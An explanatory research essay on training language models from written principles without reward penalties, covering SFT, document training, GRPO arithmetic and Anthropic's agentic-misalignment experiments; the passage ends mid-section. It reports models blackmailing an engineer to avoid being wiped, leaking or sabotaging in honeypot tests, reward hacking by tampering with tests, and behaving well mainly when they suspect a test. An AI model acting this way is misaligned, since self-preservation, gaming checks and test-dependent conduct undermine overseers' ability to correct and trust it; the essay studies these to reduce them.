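# Whether written principles can shape an AI model's dispositions without reward penalties

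## How training shapes a model's dispositions, and what counts as a penalty

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text one fragment at a time. Some of the companies that build these models also write documents about how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. These documents may list rules, rank priorities or describe a whole character. *Claude's Constitution* does all three and explains the reasons at length, because Askell and Carlsmith expect judgment backed by reasons to carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules do.

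A document of this kind changes a model only when somebody uses it in training. Developers can train the model on articles about the document, or train it to imitate example answers that follow the document. They can also have a judge score the model's answers against the document, and training then makes low-scored answers rarer. This last method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), and there are reasons to rely on it less for teaching values. No developer can stage and score every situation a model will meet, and a model that learns from scores may learn whatever earns a high score. It therefore matters how much written principles can shape a model without penalties. The answer depends on what "without penalties" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different arrangements.

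### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then an alignment stage. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to maximise

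$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

which is the average log-probability of the next token given the earlier ones. Nothing in this objective concerns good behaviour. But the text is full of people, fictional characters and fictional machines, and a network that predicts them well has picked up how each of them tends to carry on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that a model falls back on these expectations wherever later training has left a gap.

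Some developers then add document training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, define it as further training of a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content, generally before the later stages. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text and have no user and assistant turns. The learning rule is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. Baines and colleagues call the method alignment midtraining, while Kutasov and colleagues call it synthetic document fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "mid-training" for a different stage, which prepares a model for RL by training it on perhaps 100 to 500 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and code.

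Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. The model imitates both the layout of the answers and any moral reasoning they contain, so Verma's (2026) description of SFT as teaching form, in *What Broke & Why*, is too narrow here.

In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a program, such as a test that checks whether code runs. It may be a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers; RL with this kind of scorer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It may also be a language model that is given the written principles.

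Written principles can be used at every stage after pretraining. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists four kinds of training data that Claude models generate from the constitution: material that helps a model learn and understand it, conversations where it might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. The learning material suits document training, the conversations and answers suit SFT, and the rankings suit methods that compare or score answers. An earlier post, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, explains that the company's older method, Constitutional AI, first had a model revise its own answers using the principles, then used the principles to generate feedback for RL. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a project on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used a short bulleted list of good traits to produce both chat examples and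 documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, from a world in which Gemini has the traits.

A developer can also put the principles in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. This does not change the model's parameters, but context distillation can later train the model to behave as if the prompt were there.

### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from personality psychology.

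The clause about absent situations matters most, because good answers in familiar situations reveal little about what produces them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the same acceptable answer could come from a stable representation of the value in question, a rule of thumb triggered by signs of a test, a mechanism that refuses certain topics, a shortcut to reward, or a policy of deception. The paper proposes telling these apart by temporarily disturbing the model, then checking whether its earlier behavior returns in settings that do not repeat the original prompt or reward cue. It adds that a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one, so recovery alone does not show that a disposition is good.

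Baines and colleagues give a clear example of the gap between conduct and disposition, using models that assign ships to trade routes. They first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then went through SFT on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive favour the same ship, so the examples were consistent with either motive. In later tests where the two motives favoured different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the profitable option 92% of the time. The earlier documents determined which motive each model learned from the shared examples.

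How far language models have dispositions is open to question. *EigenBench* (2025) gave each of five models five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and scored the 25 combinations on values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance and the underlying model for 21%. The model therefore still affects the scores when it adopts a persona, though a paragraph of prompt can matter more. Taubenfeld and colleagues put 2,262 everyday dilemmas to 25 models, with 20 samples per dilemma. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a model's samples agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average, which is very high consistency within a single situation.

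Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' self-reports were a poor guide to the advice the same models gave. A model would endorse thinking before acting and then recommend the impulsive course. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares questionnaires with behavioural tasks across dozens of models and attributes most of the apparent profiles to the way they were measured. A study of dispositions should therefore put a model in an unfamiliar situation and record what it does.

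### The agentic misalignment test

The best-known test of that sort comes from 2025 work at Anthropic by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model acts as an agent inside a fictional organisation, with tools such as email and a goal set by its instructions. It reads messages that reveal a threat to itself or its goal, and it also finds a harmful way to remove the threat. In the blackmail version, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that its employers are about to wipe it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The researchers run the scenario many times and count how often the model threatens him. Other versions give the model a chance to leak documents, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call such set-ups honeypots, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action, as models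 from across the industry sometimes did.

The test is useful for studying principles partly because it is very different from the chat conversations that made up most safety training when Anthropic built Claude 4, the model family in which the problem was discovered. It also requires the model to act when it faces a dilemma itself, whereas most safety data show it answering a user.

The scenarios are deliberately theatrical. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Kutasov and colleagues think that a model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it accordingly. Training can also lower the blackmail rate without improving behavior as much elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic scenarios similar to the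 test, its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The test is therefore most informative about a disposition when the training data did not resemble the test and the model had not read about it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the test was published, so that the models would not have read about it.

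### What imitation does and what a penalty does

All of these methods work by changing the probabilities of answers. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT takes an answer that somebody has supplied and minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so each step makes the supplied answer more likely. RL commonly uses a policy-gradient update. The model samples an answer, a scorer grades it, and the parameters move by

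$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, a \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $a$ is the advantage, the answer's score minus the average score of comparable answers. When $a = 1$, this update is the same as an SFT step on $y$. In RL, however, the model itself writes $y$, and $a$ can be negative, in which case the step makes $y$ less likely.

A small example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The model gives A, a bad answer, with probability 0.5; B, a good one, with probability 0.3; and C, also bad, with probability 0.2. The network represents these probabilities as logits, raw numbers that it converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A step of size 1 on the logits changes the trained answer's logit by $a(1-p)$ and every other answer's logit by $-ap$, where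 $p$ is each answer's own current probability.

If the trainer penalises A, with $a = -1$, the logit of A falls by 0.5, while B gains 0.3 and C gains 0.2. If the trainer has the model imitate B instead, B gains 0.7, A loses 0.5 and C loses 0.2. Converted back into probabilities, with a third case added:

| One step | A (bad) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
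| Penalise A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Imitate B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Penalise C | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The penalty on A raises the probability of both B and C. It doesn't specify what should replace A, so the freed probability goes to whatever the model already favoured. If the starting probabilities of B and C were swapped, the same penalty would make C, the other bad answer, the most likely, at 0.43. In imitation, the example specifies the replacement, so both bad answers become less likely even though nobody has judged either of them.

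Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for single tokens. (Their gradient has an extra factor, the probability of the sampled token, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.) *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a version for a model with a few dominant options and many unlikely ones, in which nearly all the probability taken from a penalised option goes to the other dominant ones. The last row of the table matches a result in *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025). Penalising the top candidate flattens the distribution, whereas penalising a lower one can shift probability towards the top candidate, which in this example is the bad answer A.

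Real RL has a milder effect than one isolated penalty because it samples many answers and also reinforces B when B turns up. If B scores 1 and the other two score 0, the average update over all samples takes the probabilities to about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19, so C falls too. But this depends on the model sampling B. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, stress that RL gives a direct signal only on answers that the model actually samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that one RL recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model, because only the Qwen model already had habits of self-correction for RL to strengthen. If the same holds for conduct, reading and imitation are better than scoring at getting a model to produce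 good behaviour in the first place.

Penalties can still be an effective way to train a model. Zhu and colleagues used RL to train models on mathematics problems, with only rewards for correct answers in one run and only penalties for wrong answers in another. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone raised the share of test problems solved at the first attempt from 63.2% to 75.7%, slightly above rewards alone (74.1%) and close to a standard method that uses both (76.3%). With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on penalties solved 96.9%, the same as before training. The model trained on rewards dropped to 91.2%, because repeatedly reinforcing its own correct answers had made other correct answers less likely.

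These results are about mathematics and come from a model that could already solve almost every problem given enough attempts. Penalties work well when the behavior the model would turn to instead is right. Whether that holds for values depends on the model. A model that stops using blackmail may object openly or resort to a quieter form of sabotage, and the penalty does not determine which.

The example is also artificial because its answers have separate logits. In a real network, all answers to all prompts share the same parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising an entire wrong solution to a mathematics problem can also make correct solutions less likely, because wrong solutions usually contain many sound steps. The tokens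 most responsible were often good ones, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

The same spillover makes it possible to train a disposition at all. If training on one answer changed nothing else, training on chat could not affect how a model acts in a blackmail scenario. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might come to represent itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They offer this as their present understanding, and the example is hypothetical.

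### Why a penalty is relative

One might hope to avoid penalties by scoring generously, with points for good conduct and no deductions. The arithmetic of RL defeats this. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one a normalised advantage

$$a_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's score and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose that a constitution judge, a language model that scores answers by how well they follow the written principles, marks four answers out of ten and gives them 9, 8, 8 and 7. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The answer that earned 7 out of 10 gets pushed down as hard as the best one gets pushed up.

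Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. So does subtracting 10, even though the scores become −1, −2, −2 and −3 and every answer appears to be penalized. Because of the division by $s$, scores of 8.01, 8, 8 and 7.99 produce the same pushes as before, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a full mark did. Four equal scores produce no push.

The same is true of other RL methods. Zhu and colleagues note that common RL algorithms shift rewards to a mean of zero, and that PPO, an older method, compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected score. Training on the raw scores 9, 8, 8 and 7 would only appear to avoid penalties. Every sampled answer would be pushed up, but probabilities must sum to one, and adding a constant to every score has no effect on the average update over many samples.

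A penalty is a training signal that makes a particular answer less likely because a judge rated it worse than the alternatives. In RL, this means a negative advantage, whatever the sign of the original score. The definition excludes the drop in probability of A and C when the model learns to imitate B, because no judge rated them. It also excludes the KL penalty, a term in many RL objectives that helps keep the model near its starting point regardless of whether an answer is good.

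Preference training falls on the other side of the line. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) presents the best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), as a replacement for the RL stage that fits the model to the comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is

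$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \, \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. In the three-answer example, with B chosen over A and $\beta = 1$, the first step of size 1 gives about 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. The rejected answer drops, and the answer outside the pair stays where it was. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* classes DPO among the methods that are not RL, and that is correct, but a model that has been through DPO has not been spared penalties. The rejected answer need not be bad either. If both answers in a pair are decent, the less good one still takes the push.

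### Three meanings of "without penalties"

The strictest meaning is *no scoring*, where the model learns its values from text alone and nothing grades its answers. Document training, SFT on written examples and distilling a prompt into the parameters all fit this meaning. Experiments with these methods are relevant to it as long as the researchers measure behaviour before any RL. Filtering is a grey area. For one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant in honeypot scenarios and used a language model as a judge to ensure that none showed the assistant misbehaving. The judge's decisions shaped the data, but training never pushed the model away from any behaviour. Written feedback on a model's own answers is closer to a penalty. Nothing is penalised if the feedback leads to a better answer for the model to imitate, but a method that converts the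 feedback into negative weights on the original answer does impose a penalty.

A looser meaning is *rewards only*, where the developer scores conduct and rewards the good but does not punish the bad. Ordinary RL with a constitution judge does not qualify, because it penalises answers that score below the group's average, such as the 7 in a group scored 9, 8, 8 and 7. Experiments with such judges can reveal what scoring adds to text, but they cannot show that rewards suffice without penalties. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does qualify. The model produces several answers, the trainer discards the low-scored ones, and the model imitates the rest. The runs by Zhu and colleagues that used only correct answers also qualify, though they concern mathematics. Some developers use a method that partly qualifies. Instead of penalising a known exploit during RL, they tell the model in writing that the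 exploit is allowed, and rely on the wording to limit what the model learns from using it unpunished. The rest of the RL goes on as usual, including negative advantages.

Under the remaining meaning, *no scoring of values, then ordinary RL for capabilities*, a developer teaches values through text and then trains the model with rewards on coding, mathematics and tool use. This version matters most in practice, because companies will not give up RL for capabilities. It is also the hardest to satisfy, because rewards with no stated connection to values can still teach values. For example, if a model passes a coding task by tampering with the tests, the training rewards the tampering. This is an instance of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Kutasov and colleagues state that their text-based methods do not replace good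 RL training, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

Evidence on this last sense has to come from experiments that run RL after the training on text, and it matters what the RL rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through RL, but their RL environments targeted harmlessness, so the rewards scored values and favored the same ones as the documents. Baines and colleagues ran RL on their ship-assignment task, where the reward favored neither the charter nor profit, and the influence of the documents shrank. Released models cannot settle the question in any of the three senses. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on documents, on example answers and in a range of RL environments, and Kutasov and colleagues credit all of them with lowering its misalignment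 rate.

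## Fine-tuning on answers revised to fit the principles

A constitution contains few answers for a model to imitate, so a developer who wants to teach the constitution by SFT must first produce some. In 2022 Anthropic had a language model write answers and then correct them using short principles. Anthropic's recent work on Claude applies the same idea with a much longer constitution, and the effects extend well beyond the kind of conversation in the training data.

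### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and it writes in its critique that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be a crime. Next, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hack. Finally, they delete the critique and both instructions and pair the user's question with the revised answer to make an ordinary SFT example.

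Each principle paired a critique instruction with a revision instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles in what they call an ad hoc way, and many were nearly alike. An assistant revised its answers to 182,831 provocative prompts four times each, using a randomly drawn principle each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep it useful. No scorer graded this model, although the assistant that wrote its training data had been trained with RL for helpfulness.

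Crowdworkers compared the fine-tuned model with other models before it was trained further. They judged it more harmless than the helpful-only assistant, but less harmless than an assistant trained with RL on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. Imitating the revised answers had therefore closed part of the harmlessness gap between those two assistants, though the model was less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues saw this stage mainly as preparation for RL, which made the model considerably more harmless.

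The principles seem to have contributed little information. Using more of them did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revisions. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made small changes. Large models that revised without writing a critique first did almost as well, and many critiques were wrong. In the fourth critique of a response about stealing from a grocery store, the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the conversation involved no children. The model evidently already had a workable idea of harm, which the instructions got it to apply.

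The crowdworkers' conversations resembled the training prompts, so they are a poor test of how far the effect spreads. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They first fine-tuned it to follow instructions, after which it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. A larger model then critiqued and revised answers under one of four constitutions, which were based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. In the narrow version of the experiment, each model trained on 500 helpful answers and 500 revised answers from a single category of harm. The harassment set, for example, contained nothing that also involved weapons.

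All the narrow models became much safer, both in general and in categories that the researchers had kept out of their training. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The choice of constitution also affected the models' stated moral views. Models trained on consequentialist revisions agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and the Kantian ones did the reverse. This evidence is weaker because it consists of self-reports, the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the subordinate models hedged a great deal. But the researchers never scored the models' answers during training, so the safety gains spread from one kind of harm to another without depending on penalties.

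### Training on near copies of the test

Refusing one harmful user request is still fairly similar to refusing another, but the agentic misalignment test differs much more. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took the harmful action in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. The model had already been trained with RLHF, so the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues test whether unscored text can correct a model that scoring helped to shape.

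Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct approach. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots similar to the test, and a judge removed every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts (about 30 million tokens) lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. They also tried filtering by the scores of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but the results were even worse. They suspect that the preference model, much like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such settings.

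One reason filtering did so little may be that it barely increased the share of responses that contain ethical reasoning. Suppose that in some training scenario Claude takes the bait 22% of the time, declines without discussing ethics 70% of the time, and declines for ethical reasons the other 8%. (The 70 and the 8 are invented.) Once the judge removes the bad responses, the other two kinds make up about 90% and 10% of the data. A model that learned this data perfectly would never take the bait in that scenario, but it would give ethical reasons only about 10% of the time. If ethical reasoning is what carries over to new scenarios, filtering would do little to improve the model's behavior there.

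Filtering out bad conduct can also leave other habits of the model that wrote the data. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, some with harmful steps such as slowing down an unrelated program. After training on them, the open model Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of one agentic misalignment scenario, up from 4.6%. Dixit then removed every harmful step and trained the original model again, and the rate was 24.6%. Training on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the outset produced a rate of 15.5%. Something in the filtered records therefore still affected the model, though Dixit could not tell whether it was the names of the tools or the order of the calls. The finding comes from one model and a single prompt per scenario. Claude's filtered transcripts did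 lower the misalignment rate, but they too came from a model that often misbehaved when given the opportunity, and the judge checked only whether it had done so in each transcript.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment much more by changing how Claude produced the answers. They added a passage to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and removed it before training. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, is deeply opposed to deception, and argues loudly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. The researchers again discarded any transcript in which the assistant took the misaligned action the scenario tempted it to take. With roughly the same amount of data as before, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens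 it fell to about 1%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gain.

Two of the published samples show the difference. In the one produced without the added passage, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing vessels spends most of its answer on safety and downtime, and uses one sentence to rule out sabotaging a competitor. In the one produced with the passage, an assistant facing an unfair performance comparison observes that changing the data would falsify records, and plans to object through proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but a model that imitates the second also practices working out why it should. This reasoning appears in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off Claude's separate thinking mode.

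In another variant, the researchers trained the model on highly aligned answers preceded by the opposite instruction, a passage telling it to stop at nothing. Since this passage normally makes misbehaviour more likely, the model had to learn to behave well in spite of it, and the misalignment rate fell by more.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

All of these datasets looked like the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built another, which they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and Claude gives advice. It has no emails to read and no action to take. Six steps produce the data:

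1. The constitution is long, so the researchers break it into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts a prompt for each scenario. The researchers used Sonnet 4 for this because Opus 4, the larger model, was more prone to agentic misalignment.
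4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it, for instance by cutting background that a real user would not bother to give.
5. Claude writes a first answer with an added passage in its system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

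In one published example, a user who designs security for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but the approval rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new threshold. It suggests finding out what caused the earlier failure, automating the measures that are easy to reverse, and keeping human approval for those that could cause serious disruption.

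Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations lowered the misalignment rate as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots had.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answered under the ethics passage | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
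| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

Training without improving the prompts made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. But without the final rewrite, the model misbehaved almost as often as one with no extra training, even though it had been trained on the same kinds of dilemma and on answers written under an instruction to follow the constitution.

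This is surprising because an added passage alone had brought the honeypot data down to 3%. The difference may be that honeypots resemble the test, so each answer has to teach less, or that the honeypot set was ten times larger. The model doing the rewrite also had both the constitution and a finished draft to improve, and the two ablations do not separate the benefit of the constitution from that of a careful second attempt. A useful control would be to have the model improve the draft without seeing the constitution.

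The rewriting step derives from the revision step that Bai and colleagues used in 2022, but its purpose is different. They started with openly harmful answers and had the model remove the harm. In the newer pipeline, the first answer is usually acceptable already, and the rewriting brings its advice and reasons closer to a detailed text. This may be why revision now matters so much on a test where good conduct alone, as in the filtered honeypots, had helped little.

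In transcripts of the blackmail scenario, models that blackmail Kyle often reason that being wiped would end their ability to serve American interests, and that blackmail is therefore a grey area. After training on difficult advice, Claude structured its reasoning about its own choice like advice to a user. It went through five options, rejecting blackmail as coercion for its own preservation and rejecting telling the leadership about the affair as gossip. It chose to comply because the company's leaders had legitimately approved the wipe.

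The advice data differed from the test in form, but the researchers designed them with the test in mind. The pipeline started from a short description of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude used that description to pick out relevant principles from the constitution. The experiment shows that lessons about a known failing can carry over from conversation to action, but not that the same data would prevent a failing nobody had thought of.

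### Why the better test score did not spread

Kutasov and colleagues also ran their models through an automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour than the three honeypot scenarios. The model trained on the small advice dataset did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. They report that training on near copies of the honeypot scenarios did not improve performance on the assessment.

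This is probably because all honeypots share a pattern of goal, threat and convenient wrong action. A model can fit the training data by learning to decline the convenient action whenever this pattern appears, which improves its score on a test with the same pattern but doesn't change its behavior elsewhere. The advice data lacks the pattern, so a model trained on it can only improve on the test by learning something more general.

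A model can also learn to recognise the pattern as a test. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs of the agentic misalignment suite. It never misbehaved on a separate set of 100 synthetic honeypots, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it might be facing a test. It had made similar remarks during training, mostly in environments about high-stakes agentic behaviour.

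To find out whether the good conduct depended on this suspicion, researchers at Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity in the model that correspond to ideas such as fiction and testing. In the worst case, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to between 8% and 9%, close to the 11% of Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing random patterns produced no misaligned actions. The effect varied by scenario. Misbehaviour rose to just a few percent in the research sabotage test, against more than 40% for Sonnet 4, and stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Part of the improvement was therefore real, and part depended on the model suspecting a test. It is hard to say how much of that dependence came from the honeypots, because Sonnet 4.5 differed from Sonnet 4 in many other ways.

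When training its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced honeypots with conversations about users' dilemmas. Early in training the model mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end it mentioned them about as often. Anthropic suspects that the new data were partly responsible, since a model that learns to consider the motives behind a prompt will sometimes conclude that the motive is to test it. Suppressing the relevant patterns in Opus 4.5 made its behaviour only slightly worse, and in only a few settings, so its good conduct seems to depend less on noticing tests than Sonnet 4.5's did.

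### Whether the data or the training method matters more

Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of these experiments because it let them try many datasets quickly. They say they also used the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, and saw similar effects. This is directly relevant to whether penalties matter, but they give no figures.

For filtered data, the similarity is what the mathematics predicts. Let $P_\theta(\text{good} \mid x)$ be the probability that a model behaves well on prompt $x$. If the model imitates its own good answers, the average first step is in the direction

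$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, \text{good})}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{good} \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{good} \mid x)}{P_\theta(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

RL that scores good conduct 1 and bad conduct 0 has an average first step of $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{good} \mid x)$. On any one prompt, this step has the same direction as the first step of fine-tuning on only the good answers, but for a model that behaves well 78% of the time it is 0.78 times as long. Subtracting the average score turns the zeros into penalties but does not change the average step. Discarding bad answers and penalising them therefore have nearly the same effect at first. The methods diverge later because RL keeps drawing new answers from the changing model, while the filtered dataset stays fixed.

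The best datasets differed in containing answers that Claude would seldom have written unprompted. RL on the same prompts doesn't use those answers, so the model has to produce good reasoning itself at least occasionally, and the scorer has to rate that reasoning above a bare refusal. The preference model that failed as a filter would probably have failed as a source of rewards too. The prompts cannot have been decisive, since the same kinds of prompt with unrewritten answers gave 19%. The successful versions probably share a demanding standard for the answer, which a developer can apply by rewriting text or by scoring it.

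Work on SFT in general also suggests that results depend on the data, though papers disagree about which property of the data matters. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that plain SFT can generalise as well as RL or better when the data are right, and attributes many of its reported failures to restricted datasets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, attribute RL's advantage mainly to its use of answers that the model itself produced. Claude's results fit the second explanation less easily. Training on the model's own filtered honeypot answers had little effect, while training on answers it wrote under an added instruction had far more, even though these were further from its normal output. Del Pinal and colleagues got broad improvements from revisions written by a different model.

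Changing the data also helps when the method stays fixed. In a separate RL experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts, along with descriptions of tools the model never needed, to training conversations built around harmful requests. They left the users' requests unchanged, and performance on the honeypot tests improved noticeably faster.

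## Training on documents that describe the principles

The datasets described so far all contained answers for a model to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice data worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, so they tried a more general way to teach the content of the constitution. In this method, called document training, the model reads about the constitution in blog posts, memos and short stories. These texts don't instruct the model to behave like the assistant they describe.

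### From a few pages to millions of tokens

Training a model on one text thousands of times would mostly teach it to recite that text, so a developer needs many different documents with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues have Claude write them. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these types into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. For each subtype, Claude drafts several documents in a row with the whole constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude compares each draft with the constitution and rewrites it. The researchers then score the documents for consistency with the constitution and discard those that score poorly.

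The documents have to look real without inventing facts, because the model would learn any false claims along with the constitution. They should not all praise the constitution, and some criticise it. But any quotation from Claude must fit the constitution, because a model that reads about Claude misbehaving could learn that Claude behaves that way. The prompt bans names such as Chen and Sarah to prevent repetition. Some documents are deliberately off topic, such as stories about a well-behaved AI that never mention the constitution. They are included because the pretraining data of a well-behaved model would probably have contained such stories.

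Baines and colleagues started from a much shorter text, the half-page charter for assigning crews to trade routes. They crossed 36 workplace situations with 68 types of document. For each combination, a planning model chose titles, audiences and summaries without being given the charter or the profit motive. Other models then wrote each planned document twice, once for each motive, so the two collections differ in little besides the motive. In one document, a dispatch auditor explains on a professional network why an automated clerk must not consider which crew is closest to the quay. Half of the documents work through a concrete case, and the other half only describe the practice. A judge model accepted 94,733 of the 117,501 documents, or about 47.5 million tokens for each motive. The largest models were trained on four passes through these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary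 pretraining text.

### Why reading might change conduct

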